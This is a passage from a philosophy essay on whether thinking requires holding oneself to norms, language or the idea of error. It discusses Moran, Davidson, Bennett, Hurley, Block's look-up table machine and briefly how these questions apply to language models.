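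Marcus gives a more ambitious reply, starting from Lewis Carroll's 1895 story in which a tortoise accepts *p* and that *p* implies *q*, but refuses to conclude that *q*. Achilles keeps giving him further premises, and none of them helps. Marcus says it would be no better to give the tortoise a mechanism that makes him believe *q* once he has accepted enough premises, because the belief would then be something that happened to him, and he wouldn't have inferred it.

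Marcus concludes that there can't always be an extra step between seeing that a conclusion follows and believing it. People sometimes fail to believe what follows from their beliefs. Someone might say that he has never visited a landlocked country, although he knows that he has been to Switzerland and that Switzerland is landlocked. This happens because he hasn't put these beliefs together. Once he does, and sees what follows, he already believes that he has visited a landlocked country.

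On this view, holding oneself to a standard is part of believing, so there is no separate intention to act on and no regress. Marcus is even wary of calling a belief an attempt to know something, because "attempt" suggests that believing is voluntary. This view seems to be the best way to keep what is attractive in Moran's condition, but it replaces the intention with an understanding that false beliefs are mistakes.

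It also depends on Marcus's claim that there is no other solution to the tortoise's problem. Someone could answer that understanding an inference just *is* having a mechanism that reliably moves one from premises to conclusions, provided it is connected in the right way to everything else one can do. Neither reply explains how a creature gets its first thoughts, which remains a problem if the intention, or the understanding that replaces it, has to come before all other thoughts.

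Another charge of circularity against Moran concerns self-knowledge. Carlos Moya took him to hold that we know what we believe because we know our reasons for avowing it, and objected that this view is circular. Fricke (2013), in *First Person Authority and Knowledge of One’s Own Actions*, answers the objection but also denies that Moran meant to defend that view. Even if Fricke is right on both points, that doesn't solve the regress about reasoning.

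### Is the condition too intellectual?

Like Heal's condition, Moran's seems to exclude babies, and perhaps adults who rarely think about norms of reasoning. Cameron agrees that self-awareness and explicit consideration of norms make a major difference to a creature's point of view. But she thinks requiring them would exclude some of what we mean by thought.

The condition is easier to meet if the intention needn't mention norms. Suppose a four-year-old is counting plates, loses her place, says "wait" and starts again. She is trying to get the number right, and she can do that without having the idea of a norm. *Expressivism, self-knowledge, and rational agency* uses ideas from Davidson and Moran to sketch a kind of rational agency that requires no thoughts about one's own thoughts.

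The philosopher Matthew Boyle also separates self-awareness from reflection. As Roessler explains in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Boyle thinks "non-positional" self-awareness is essential to the human mind, while the capacity to reflect is a further accomplishment. The girl might have non-positional awareness of her counting while her attention is on the plates. Roessler questions how well the two parts of Boyle's view fit together, but some such distinction seems necessary if young children are to count as rational.

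It's less clear that this helps with animals. McLear (2022) distinguishes an *additive* view, on which rationality is one more mental capacity, from a *transformative* view, on which it changes how all the others work. Marcus holds a transformative view, and thinks recent philosophers have understated how intellectual the human mind is. But he says his topic is creatures who see what else must be true, given what they already believe. He doubts that border collies do this, though he doesn't deny that they are clever in some other way. So even if he is right about human reasoning, he hasn't shown that every thinker must hold itself to a standard.

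Some transformative theorists count a capacity as rational if we can sensibly ask "Why?" about some of the things done with it. Hegarty (2025), in *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of ‘Creeping Rationalism’*, objects that this test counts far too many capacities as rational. If Ines holds her breath to avoid scattering spores, for example, we can sensibly ask her why. Breathing would then be a rational capacity, and these theorists hold that natural science can't completely explain rational capacities. But it would be surprising if physiology couldn't completely explain breathing. Hegarty argues that the promising ways of limiting the test are either circular or inconsistent with the theory's main commitments.

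An interpretationist can avoid this problem because she needn't say anything about the limits of science. She can say that Ines had a reason for holding her breath and leave the rest of the explanation to physiologists. But she shouldn't use the "Why?" test to decide which capacities involve holding oneself to norms, since the test doesn't distinguish reasoning about spores from breathing near them.

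Hegarty (2025) argues in *Practically Rational Animals* that if some animals reason about how to achieve their ends, and individually come up with new solutions, they are probably self-conscious. He opposes both the view that rationality requires *conceptual* self-consciousness and the view that animals can be rational without any self-consciousness. If he is right, an inventive animal could have something like a standpoint of its own without a concept of belief or of a norm. That weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that such an animal intends to reason well. It also leaves open whether a less inventive animal might think.

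Moran's premise about the meaning of "believe" may cause trouble here. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a critique of such theories, argues that if other animals don't perceive in exactly the sense that we do, they don't perceive at all. We can argue similarly about belief. When the doorbell rings and the dog runs to the door, its owner might say "We both think there's someone there". If "think" means the same for both of them, and the dog has no intention to conform to norms, then such an intention can't be part of what thinking is.

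Moran could reply that the owner is speaking loosely, or that the argument for a single meaning applies only to creatures that can agree and disagree in words. But an argument limited to those creatures can't show that all thinkers must be like them. It shows at most that anyone who can say "I believe" must be able to make up her own mind about what is true.

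## Whether a thinker needs language and the idea of error

Moran's argument about "I believe" applies only to creatures that can speak, but Davidson thinks that no other creatures have beliefs at all. Cameron quotes his claim in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that "someone cannot have a belief unless he understands the possibility of being mistaken". Many readers of that essay weren't persuaded, as Davidson acknowledges in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). He tried again in "Rational Animals", which first appeared in 1982. Taken together, the two essays argue roughly as follows:

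1. A creature that has any thoughts has beliefs.
2. To have a belief, a creature must understand that it may be mistaken.
3. To understand this, it must grasp the contrast between what it believes and what is so.
4. It can grasp this contrast only by communicating with others in language.
5. So a creature without language has no thoughts.

The conclusion depends on the fourth step because no other premise mentions language. Without that step, the argument would show at most that every thinker has the idea of error, and perhaps a clever animal could have that idea too.

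### The dog, the missile and the coin

Davidson starts with an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog misses this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought we could rightly say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson adds that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could hold the first belief without the second, since she might not know how old the tree is. Davidson also argues that nothing can think of an object as a tree without many general beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water, and that we have no idea how to tell whether a dog has these.

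A dog's behaviour can reveal some of these distinctions. If we rubbed the cat's scent on a third tree, we could find out whether the dog was looking for the cat where it last saw it or where it could smell it. No such test seems likely to show that the dog thinks of the oak as old. So the dog's thoughts may be much coarser than ours, but that doesn't mean it has none. Davidson himself says these points suggest only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language.

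Davidson grants that attributing beliefs and desires to dogs explains what they do quite well, and that we may be justified in doing so. But he thinks we could still be wrong. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might reasonably say that one wanted to destroy a plane. They would be wrong because a missile isn't capable of the rich range of behaviour that a thinker must have. An interpretationist can agree, since the observer would discover this by watching the missile in more situations. Davidson accepts that dogs are much more like people in this respect, so he needs to identify something else that they lack.

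Davidson's answer relies on surprise. Suppose you believe there's a coin in your pocket, but you empty the pocket and find nothing. He holds that to be surprised, you have to notice the contrast between what you believed and what you now believe, and so come to think that your earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Just losing the earlier belief isn't enough. He claims that nothing could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises like this, and so that every believer has the concept of belief and the idea of a reality independent of belief.

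Davidson's argument skips a step. A dog that runs to its bowl and finds it empty may stop, sniff the floor and look around the kitchen. Its expectation has failed, and it acts accordingly. It's plausible that anything with beliefs can have its expectations fail, but Davidson needs the stronger claim that it can also think, "What I believed was false." He gives no argument that having beliefs requires being able to think this, rather than just being able to drop one belief and form another.

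### Could anything but language supply the idea of error?

Davidson says that talking to others is enough to give a creature the idea of error, because two people can disagree only if they have the same world in mind. He admits that he doesn't know how to show that nothing else would be enough, and offers an analogy instead. If he were bolted to the ground, he could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance. Someone who can move can find an object's direction from each end of a line, then use the line's length to work out how far away the object is. Similarly, two creatures stand at the ends of a line formed by language, and together they get the idea of how things really are.

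According to Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, the analogy rests on the assumption that a creature has a concept only if its experience and behaviour give it some scope for applying that concept. Conversation clearly gives people scope for applying the idea of error. For example, if a friend sets off for a shop you know is shut, you can make sense of this by supposing that he wrongly believes it is open. But Ludwig doubts that a person must have talked to others to have the concept, because her concepts depend on what she can do now, not on how she became able to do it. She might then need only the ability to communicate. That would still require language, so the argument depends on whether there are other ways to get two contrasting views of the same world.

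One person can have both views at different times. In Ludwig's example, someone sees what he takes to be a man on a hillside, walks closer, and finds a small withered tree. He knows that men don't turn into trees, so he has to give up one of his beliefs. Cameron reports two similar suggestions from Verheggen (1997). A creature might get the idea of error when its present experience conflicts with past experience, or when one sense conflicts with another, as when an oar looks bent in the water but feels straight.

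Davidson could reply that a second look is only another reaction. In a later essay he says that without a second person there is no basis for judging that a reaction is wrong. But both friends might take the tree for a man, and Davidson accepts that people can agree on something false. Another person's opinion can't guarantee the truth, so it must give us the idea of error by providing something to compare with our own view, which a second look also provides.

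Ludwig also suggests that a creature might identify someone else's view without sharing a language with them. Hurley describes experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. The subordinate always saw where the food was. It was more likely to go for food that the dominant hadn't seen anyone hide or move, and it got more food when a new dominant replaced the one that had been watching. The subordinates seem to have been sensitive to what their rivals had seen, but this doesn't require the idea that a rival believes something false. Hurley treats the interpretation of these early results as speculative.

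Like Heal's and Moran's conditions, Davidson's view makes it hard to explain how anyone starts to think. He holds that no one can have beliefs, desires or the idea of truth without having all three, and says we have no words to describe a child who is on the way to having them.

### Correcting a mistake and knowing that one made it

A creature can correct a mistake without having the idea of a mistake. Ludwig says that replacing a belief about a man with one about a tree doesn't require the concept of belief, and only gives someone who already has that concept an occasion to use it.

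Hurley's discussion of control systems supports this. A system that guides movement can work faster by predicting the results of its movements instead of waiting for feedback. When a prediction fails, the system can return to relying on feedback and adjust how it predicts. Hurley calls such failures local glitches and distinguishes them from mistakes by the whole animal. Something like this could happen in a person's arm as she reaches for a cup, without her thinking she was wrong about where the cup was.

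Better evidence would be that the creature distinguishes having been wrong from a change in the world. Suppose Malcolm's dog finally notices the cat in the maple. The cat might have gone straight there, or it might have climbed the oak and jumped across. A dog that only keeps its information up to date will run to the maple in either case. A dog that could tell the difference might later trust its glimpses less if the cat had gone straight to the maple, and watch the gaps between trees if it had jumped. Even this wouldn't settle the matter, because it might show only that the dog is educable.

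A person can settle it by saying, "The cat was never in the oak," even when this makes no difference to where she looks next. But her statement expresses a belief about the past, and Bennett once argued that creatures without language can't have such beliefs.

### Bennett's honeybees

Bennett recalls in *Preface of second edition of Rationality* (1986) that, while working on Kant in the spring of 1963, he caught himself treating the ability to judge something as the ability to say it. He realised that he didn't believe this, but he couldn't explain why an amoeba that moves away from a drop of acid isn't showing that it thinks there is acid there. He spent the summer writing about the problem, and the result was *Rationality* (1964).

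In that book, "rationality" means whatever about the human intellect makes people different in kind from other known animals. Bennett begins with the dances of honeybees and asks what we would have to add to the bees' behaviour to make it rational. Dennett, in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, a chapter in a collection on neglected philosophical classics, gives Bennett's three reasons for starting there. First, it's easier to see where to start adding to behaviour that clearly isn't rational. Second, we are less likely to be distracted by features of human talk that matter to us but have nothing to do with rationality. Third, a philosopher who studies bees won't be tempted to answer the question by looking into his own mind.

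Bennett argues that real bees dance in a regular way but don't *have* rules, because a creature has a rule only if it can break it. So he imagines bees that can recognise a dance that breaks the rules and respond with a denial. He then adds dances about the past and future, dances about danger, and parts that the bees can recombine, so that they can report that there was food in one place and will be danger in another. The bees must also be able to challenge a denial, since otherwise one irresponsible bee could deprive the whole community of its reasons for any claim. They therefore need to be able to object that a bee has given a bad reason, which takes some grasp of what makes a reason good in general. Such bees are close to meeting Heal's requirement that a reasoner take part in assessing reasoning.

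Bennett concluded that a creature without language can't *show* that it has beliefs about the past or general beliefs, and he inferred that it can't have them. For example, a dog that digs where it buried a bone yesterday may remember burying it, but believing that a bone is there now would explain the digging just as well. A dog that avoids every wasp may believe that all wasps sting, or it may just expect each wasp it meets to sting. An interpretationist should accept the inference from "can't show" to "can't have" if no possible behaviour could show the belief. Someone who thinks that beliefs are inner states has no such reason to accept it.

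Bennett also argued that general beliefs and beliefs about the past require each other. The scrub jays that learn how quickly foods spoil help show why this might be so. A jay that believes it hid a worm here some days ago can't infer the worm's present state unless it also has a general belief about how long worms last. Its evidence for that general belief would come from worms it dug up in the past. But the jays also cast some doubt on the claim that such beliefs need language, because their choices depend on what they hid and how it has kept before. Bennett could reply that a jay only registers which stores are worth visiting now, but this would become less convincing if a bird used information about what it had done in more varied ways.

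Bennett retracted these arguments in *Linguistic Behaviour* in 1976. Ten years later, in the preface, he said that the retraction had been "too hasty" and that the arguments still seemed worth considering. But he gave up the use he had made of them in interpreting Kant. He had reasoned that thinking "I think" requires the concept of something that has lasted for some time, and therefore the ability to make judgements about the past. He now saw that a thought about something with a past needn't be a thought *about* its past.

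Bennett also regretted one consequence of starting with bees. The philosopher Paul Grice's theory of meaning begins with a single act, such as a gesture by which someone means something. Bennett admired the theory but couldn't fit it into a book that began with a whole system of behaviour. He thought this had prevented him from giving a good positive account of how belief is related to language.

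The book had less influence than it might have had, partly, Dennett suggests, because it appeared in a series known for studies of how people ordinarily talk about the mind. That style of philosophy was already in decline by the mid-1960s. Dennett admits that he misread and underestimated the book himself, absorbed some of its ideas, and later reinvented them without realising it.

Dennett's main criticism is that Bennett doesn't quite distinguish doing something for a reason from *having* a reason to do it. Some gazelles leap high while a predator is chasing them. Leaping shows that they are strong and not worth pursuing, and it evolved because it has that effect, but a gazelle needn't understand any of this. Dennett would say that the gazelle leaps for a reason it doesn't have. In the terms used here, its leap accords with the reason, and natural selection explains why, but the gazelle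 may not be responding to that reason. Dennett adds that Bennett's strict standard for communication would exclude young children, who say thousands of things before they clearly have reasons for saying them.

Bennett never thought that *all* belief requires language. In *Thoughtful Brutes*, he conjectures that many animals have beliefs and wants, and rejects W. V. Quine's view that attributing them is just a dramatic way of speaking, where we imagine ourselves in the animal's place. So even if Bennett's 1964 arguments succeed, Malcolm's dog can still believe that a cat is up the oak now.

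### Reasons that hold only in some settings

Hurley defends the stronger claim that an animal can act for reasons of its own even if it cannot apply those reasons outside a particular setting. She describes such animals as having islands of practical rationality. They lack full conceptual abilities, which would let them take a thought apart, recombine its elements and use them in reasoning about any subject.

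One of her examples is Sheba, a chimpanzee studied by the psychologist Sarah Boysen. Sheba could point to either of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in the dish she pointed to, and Sheba got the others. To get more, she had to point to the smaller number, but she kept pointing to the larger. Boysen, who had already taught her the numerals from 1 to 4, then put numerals in the dishes instead of sweets. Without more training, Sheba began to choose the smaller numeral well above chance. When the sweets came back, she went back to pointing to the larger number.

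Hurley prefers the explanation that numerals let the animals use a reason that was otherwise unavailable to them, though she doesn't regard the question as closed. Another possibility is that Sheba understood all along what she should do, but couldn't stop herself pointing at a big pile of sweets. Hurley thinks a later experiment with several chimpanzees counts against this. When the choice was between real sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other, the sweets should have been especially hard to resist. But three of the chimpanzees did as well as they did with two numerals, while two performed at chance.

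Sheba did better with symbols, which suggests that symbols can extend what an animal is able to do for a reason. This is a much weaker claim than Davidson's, that an animal needs language to have any reasons. The numerals helped Sheba to get more sweets, but she wasn't discussing the sweets with anyone, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the numerals gave her the idea that her beliefs could be false.

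Hurley agrees with Davidson that acting for a reason requires the possibility of mistake. There has to be a difference between failing to achieve one goal and successfully pursuing another. But Hurley doesn't think the animal has to understand that it can make mistakes. If Sheba wanted more sweets, as her choices with numerals suggest, then pointing to the larger pile was a mistake even if she never thought of it as one.

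Hurley doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument that animals can make mistakes in this sense. A person who, like Hurley's monkey, reasons correctly about rank but not about fruit may be applying a general rule badly, or perfectly applying a rule that covers only rank. Saul Kripke made this kind of problem famous, and it's no easier to solve for people, even though they can talk. Part of Hurley's answer is that evolution gives an animal's abilities functions, which they can fail to perform. An interpretationist who doesn't want thought to depend on ancestry can appeal instead to the goals that make best sense of the rest of the animal's behaviour.

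The demand for language therefore seems to rule out only some kinds of thought. A creature without language may be unable to think that its earlier belief was false, or that a certain way of reasoning is bad in general. It is harder to say whether it can have other beliefs about the past, or simpler general beliefs. But none of this rules out beliefs about what is in front of it, or desires that those beliefs help it satisfy. Even if a creature needs language to have the idea of error, we could still say that Malcolm's dog wrongly believes the cat is up the oak.

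## Look-up tables and remote control as test cases

A creature that could say "The cat was never in the oak" and then ask how it came to think otherwise would seem to meet Davidson's condition, and perhaps Bennett's, Heal's and Moran's too. But philosophers have imagined things that would say this at the right moment, yet produce their behaviour in such a simple or strange way that many people deny that they think. If these people are right, even behaviour that seems to include learning and self-criticism can't guarantee that something thinks.

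### The chess player who doesn't know it's a game

The mildest case comes from William Child's 1994 book on interpretation, as Cameron reports it. A woman seems to play chess extremely well. We are inclined to say that she thinks her queen is in danger or that a pawn is worth sacrificing. Then we find out that she looks up every move in a giant table. When we question her, she has no idea why the moves are good, or even that she is playing a game.

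Her moves form a regular and successful pattern, but she doesn't have the thoughts about chess that would explain it. Cameron denies that this shows patterns aren't enough for thought, because other thoughts explain her behaviour. She wants to follow the table, and she believes that it lists a certain move for the arrangement in front of her. This interpretation accounts for her moves, her searches through the table and her blank looks when we ask about strategy, while the chess interpretation accounts only for the moves. If a misprint in the table listed a move that gave away her queen for nothing, she would play it without hesitating.

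So the interpretationist can deny that the woman has thoughts about chess without looking inside her head. The case shows that an interpretation has to fit all of a subject's behaviour, and that we can go wrong by considering too little of it.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's machine is harder to deal with, because its wider behaviour doesn't reveal that it lacks thought. Block uses it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever.

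A judge and the machine exchange typed sentences for up to an hour. Nobody can type more than a finite number of different strings of sentences in that time. A large team with a generous grant could therefore, in principle, list all the strings in which the machine's side of the conversation is sensible. The machine then works like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
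3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The team might write all the replies in the character of one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They could also build a robot in the same way, as long as its senses have limited resolution. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains grids of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of grids can arrive in a given time, so the team could store a suitable movement for each sequence.

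Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We can't judge Jones's own chess ability from these games. But if one grandmaster leaves, Jones has no next move to copy, so we can expose him in the same way as Child's player. We can't expose the machine this way within its hour, because the team has prepared it for any question about chess or anything else.

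### The body controlled from Mars

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagines a human body with no brain, which he calls The Body. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars, which stores a huge but finite list of conditionals. Each conditional gives what a typical person with a certain past would do in response to a certain stimulus. The Body therefore behaves as a person would in any circumstances. Peacocke thinks it is still just a "Martian marionette" with no beliefs or desires, because no states in The Body or the computer are related to each other as belief, memory, experience and intention are supposed to be.

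Cameron doubts there is a typical human response to most things, so she has the Martians give The Body a character of its own. Byrne thinks the Martians and the distance are misleading. If it mattered that thinking beings were in control, an interpreter would have to know whether the Martians think before she could judge The Body. But the Martians might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians. Byrne suggests shrinking the computer and putting it in The Body's head, which shouldn't change our verdict.

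Dennett accepts that The Body thinks, and says its brain is just in an unusual place. But if the Martian program were coordinating several bodies, he would count the program as the thinker. We could discover this without going to Mars, for example if bodies that had never met kept acting on each other's information. As with the chess player, we would have interpreted too small a part of what was going on. Cameron agrees with Dennett's verdict on The Body but points out that Dennett doesn't address Peacocke's reason for denying that it thinks.

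### How big is the table?

A string of 200 words takes only a minute or two to say. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁰⁰, such strings. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if just ten words could sensibly come next at each point, 10²⁰⁰ strings would remain. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block gives a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for a whole hour, assuming 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each, though he calls part of this calculation "utterly arbitrary".

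The team can save space by arranging the strings as a tree and storing a single reply to each thing the judge might say. Then only the judge's words multiply the branches. If she contributes 100 of the 200 words and has ten options for each, the tree needs 10¹⁰⁰ branches. But the machine must reply to whatever she types, including nonsense. If she can use any of the 10,000 words, her 100 words could form 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences.

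If each branch took up one atom, the observable universe would run out of atoms after the judge's eightieth word if she chose each word from ten options, and after her twentieth if she didn't limit herself to ten. The robot would need even more branches, because a single picture of 100 by 100 black or white dots can take about 10³⁰¹⁰ different forms.

### Does it matter that the machine is impossible?

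An interpretationist might dismiss the machine because it couldn't exist. Block replies that his opponents are making a claim about the *concept* of intelligence, so a logically possible machine is enough to refute them. He also suggests that the machine might not break the laws of nature. If matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a head.

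Cameron accepts the main point. Without some special reason, it would be strange for an interpretationist to say that the concept of thought depends on which insides are physically possible but not on the insides a thinker actually has.

Any look-up table small enough to exist would fail within a few sentences against a determined judge, so a long and sensible conversation is excellent evidence that something else is producing the replies. The size a table would need to do better also gives us a reason to be careful about our reactions to the case. Cameron suggests that some people may be confusing the feeling that such a machine couldn't exist with the feeling that it wouldn't think if it did. Anyone who feels sure that it *would* think should be equally cautious.

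### Can the extra conditions exclude it?

The table seems to meet Bennett's condition even though nothing in it ever changes, because the machine looks up the whole conversation so far, not just the latest remark. Suppose Lena tells it that her neighbour predicts rain whenever his knee aches. In one stored conversation she reports that he has been right six times running, and in another that he has been wrong each time. Both end with her saying that his knee aches today and asking whether to cancel her picnic. The stored reply is to cancel it in the first conversation and to go ahead in the second.

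This passes the test for educability, since only the sign's record differs between the two conversations. The table is just a fixed function from histories to acts, written out entry by entry. The machine can also seem inquisitive. If Lena hasn't mentioned the neighbour's record, the stored reply might be a question about it, but not if she has.

The other conditions don't exclude the machine either. It could do what Heal's reasoner does. If Lena argued that her knee must cause the rain because it always aches first, the machine could reply that cocks crow before sunrise and don't cause it, and half an hour later find the same fault in her argument about a horoscope. To meet Moran's condition, it could notice that it has added up the cost of the picnic carelessly, say that it wants to get the total right, and go back over each item. To meet Davidson's, it could say that it had believed the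 picnic was on Sunday and now sees that this was false.

Suppose a thinker meets some condition on behaviour, and an hour of conversation is enough to show it. The team could fill the table with what that thinker would say in every possible hour-long conversation, and the machine would then meet the condition too. So no purely behavioural condition that we can check in a limited time will distinguish the thinker from the machine.

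Bennett's preference for simple physical explanations doesn't exclude the machine either, at least for an interpreter who can't look inside. No short stimulus-response rule covers what it says to Lena, and describing it as a cautious friend who wants her picnic to succeed is much shorter than listing the entries. Its useful replies aren't a coincidence, because the team designed them. Someone who looks inside can say that a single mechanism is at work, since the machine always finds a match and gives the next sentence, but that is a point about its internal workings.

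### What the limit on length changes

A look-up table covers conversations only up to some maximum length, after which the machine has no reply stored. We could therefore try to rule out such machines by requiring a thinker to be able to go on indefinitely, or by letting the judge choose the length of the test at random. Block answers that people also have limits, since few of us could pass a test lasting ninety years and nobody could pass one lasting five hundred.

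People might eventually lose the ability to converse even if they didn't die. If human memory has no way of erasing old information, someone who lived long enough would fill it up. Block says that such a person could still have been intelligent before that happened. This responds to what seems a natural objection, that death merely interrupts people while the machine would run out of replies however well we maintained it.

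One could also ignore limits of memory and say that our capacity for language would let us continue a conversation for ever if we had unlimited memory, stayed motivated and never went mad. Block agrees that people probably have this capacity and that his machine lacks it. But he says a behaviourist can't appeal to the difference, because she can't describe the capacity without separating language from memory and motivation, which means theorising about mental mechanisms. An interpretationist who isn't trying to define thought in non-mental terms can use some of this mental vocabulary, but she still can't make a particular inner mechanism a condition of thought.

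The interpretationist could rely instead on how the two would behave if they had more time. But if the table ran out of replies later, that wouldn't show it hadn't thought earlier. If a disease were certain to end a man's mental life at noon on Friday, he could still think on Thursday. Block also describes a machine whose programmers keep adding strings without ever seeing what the judge has typed. It has no fixed limit, and he thinks it is no more intelligent than the original. So a judge with enough time could use the limit to detect the table, but the limit isn't a good reason to say that the machine never thought.

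### What Block concludes

Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it there. He therefore concludes that intelligence depends on inner processing as well as behaviour, a view he calls psychologism.

On his view, thinkers need not resemble us inside. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, although their psychology works quite differently from ours, and says it would be chauvinist to deny that they are intelligent. He excludes only processing that isn't "rich" enough. He suggests that this richness may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits he can't say much more about it.

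Dennett proposed a smaller change to the behavioural view. He defined intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each step added to the task multiplies the resources needed. Block replies that this is already a condition on inner processing, so Dennett has conceded Block's main point. He also thinks the condition is unclear. People may not qualify if a thinker must avoid the explosion altogether, because our brains may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. But if postponing it is enough, some version of the table may qualify in a short test.

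### Does the machine have the wrong history?

An interpreter can learn about a thing's past without examining its insides, so one might try to argue from the origin of the machine's replies that it doesn't think. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami compares the machine to Christian in the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who woos Roxane with poetic lines that Cyrano whispers to him. Christian has no poetic ability of his own, and Ben-Yami thinks the machine similarly has no intelligence of its own. If its programmers had entered silly answers, it could have done nothing about them.

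Cameron argues that the machine differs from Christian because it can answer the judge without any signal reaching its programmers, whereas Christian can't answer Roxane unless Cyrano hears her. Christian also listens to Cyrano and decides to repeat him, which is how we know that the lines aren't Christian's own. The machine doesn't listen to its programmers and needn't know that it had any. As for the silly answers, people would also talk nonsense if something went wrong with whatever supports their thinking. Cameron accepts that the machine can't have an idea that nobody has had before, but that is a special kind of creativity, and a person could think all her life without showing it.

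It's also unclear why depending on others in this way should rule out thought. Some religious believers hold that God has predestined everything they think and do, and they don't conclude that they have no thoughts. Block says that a machine that came into existence by cosmic accident, with replies nobody had devised, would be just as unintelligent, so he doesn't rely on this dependence either.

Child suggests a different problem with the machine's past, which is that it may never have had any contact with the things it seems to discuss, so perhaps it can't be thinking about them. Davidson said something similar about the "swampman", an exact copy of himself that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp.

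Cameron points out that the programmers have seen sunsets and picnics, so the machine has an indirect connection to them. The Martians may never have visited Earth, but we can change the story so that The Body starts out as a baby and learns about dogs by meeting dogs and about rain by getting wet. The robot could start the same way, with a table that covers its whole childhood. Both would then have the right history by the time they talk about dogs, yet still work by look-up. So the appeal to history excludes at most some beings that work by look-up. It also fits badly with the view that frozen animals are interpretable whatever their history.

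### Accepting strange thinkers

Cameron concludes that an interpretationist should count the machine and The Body as thinkers, and explain why people find this hard to believe. Following Child, she suggests that people doubt it because they picture someone consulting a table. Such a person could converse without having the thoughts her words expressed, just as Child's player makes moves without thinking about chess. But the machine doesn't consult its table in that sense, any more than we consult our neurons. The looking up is part of what would make the machine's thinking possible, and the machine needn't be aware that it is happening.

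For the same reason, she rejects Dennett's suggestion that the machine merely "does its thinking at a strange time", like Oscar Wilde lying awake to prepare witty replies for the next day. Wilde would remember preparing them. If the robot says "What a beautiful sunrise", it hasn't rehearsed the remark, and its programmers didn't have that thought on its behalf, because they weren't there to see the sunrise.

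Cameron also notes that people have a long record of denying minds to others, including people of other races, before getting to know them. If the robot made us laugh, had good ideas for joint projects and took spiteful revenge when we insulted it, we might change our minds about it.

These reasons weaken the intuition against the machine, but they don't answer Block. He objects that the processing is too simple, and he doesn't assume that the machine would have to be aware of its table. The charge of chauvinism also has little force against him, because he accepts that the Martians are intelligent. Peacocke objects that the inner states aren't related in the right way. Cameron replies only that the packets of stored information needn't be the beliefs, and that neither philosopher has shown that the packets couldn't support genuine beliefs at a higher level. She leaves aside the larger question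 of how thoughts cause behaviour.

So the machine doesn't refute interpretationism, but interpretationists have to accept that it thinks. Anyone who is certain that it can't think should require something of a thinker's internal workings. Adding learning or self-assessment to the behavioural requirements won't rule the machine out, because the table can supply the behaviour that shows them.

### Language models

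Similar questions arise about language models, whose weights usually stay fixed during a conversation while their replies depend on what came before. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts Davidson's way of interpreting people, which uses only behaviour, with "computational" interpretation, which also uses a system's weights, internal activity and history. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act, but an interpretationist can make only the dispositions a condition of thought. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, raises the objection that her view attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. One way to avoid this dispute is to speak of "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains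 that a quasi-belief is what interpretationists call a belief, without the claim that it really is one.

Whether fixed weights make a system static depends on what we are interpreting. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Suppose a user shows early on that a website is unreliable, and the entity still discounts it forty turns later, but would have trusted it if it had proved accurate. The entity has changed how it uses a source of evidence, so its pattern is dynamic even though the weights are fixed. This also complicates Chalmers's suggestion that a network's standing beliefs are in its weights and its active ones in its activations, because the belief that the website is unreliable is a standing one that depends on the record of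 the conversation. In a new thread without that record, the system will trust the website again.

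## How to judge whether a system responds to reasons

The man in Cameron's example who always makes correct knight's moves seems to be responding to the rule, since he would be very unlikely to keep succeeding by luck. Suppose we put the knight back on a central square before each move. Eight of the other 63 squares are a knight's move away, so if he chose among the 63 at random, he would make a correct move with probability 8/63, or about 13 per cent. The probability of ten correct moves in a row would be (8/63)¹⁰, or about 1 in 900 million.

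So his ten knight's moves almost certainly weren't luck. But he may be copying them from somebody at the next board, or repeating a routine of them that he learned as a party trick, rather than following the rule. He would almost certainly make the ten moves in all three cases, so anyone who thought these explanations equally likely beforehand should still think so after ten moves, or after ten thousand.

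Someone who copies his neighbour's chess moves can be responding to a reason too. He may want to pass for a chess player, much as Child's chess player wants to follow her table. So we need to find out which reasons a player responds to, as well as whether he responds to any, and to do that we have to change something. For example, we could tell him that in today's game knights move three squares one way and one across. If he is following the rules of the game, his moves should change at once. If he is repeating a routine, they won't change, and if he is copying, they will change only when his neighbour's do.

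### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose something waters plants in a greenhouse every night. We can watch it and rearrange the greenhouse, but we don't know whether it is a person, a trained animal or a machine. So far it has watered every plant with drooping leaves, and all of those plants had dry soil. It might be responding to their need for water or only to the droop.

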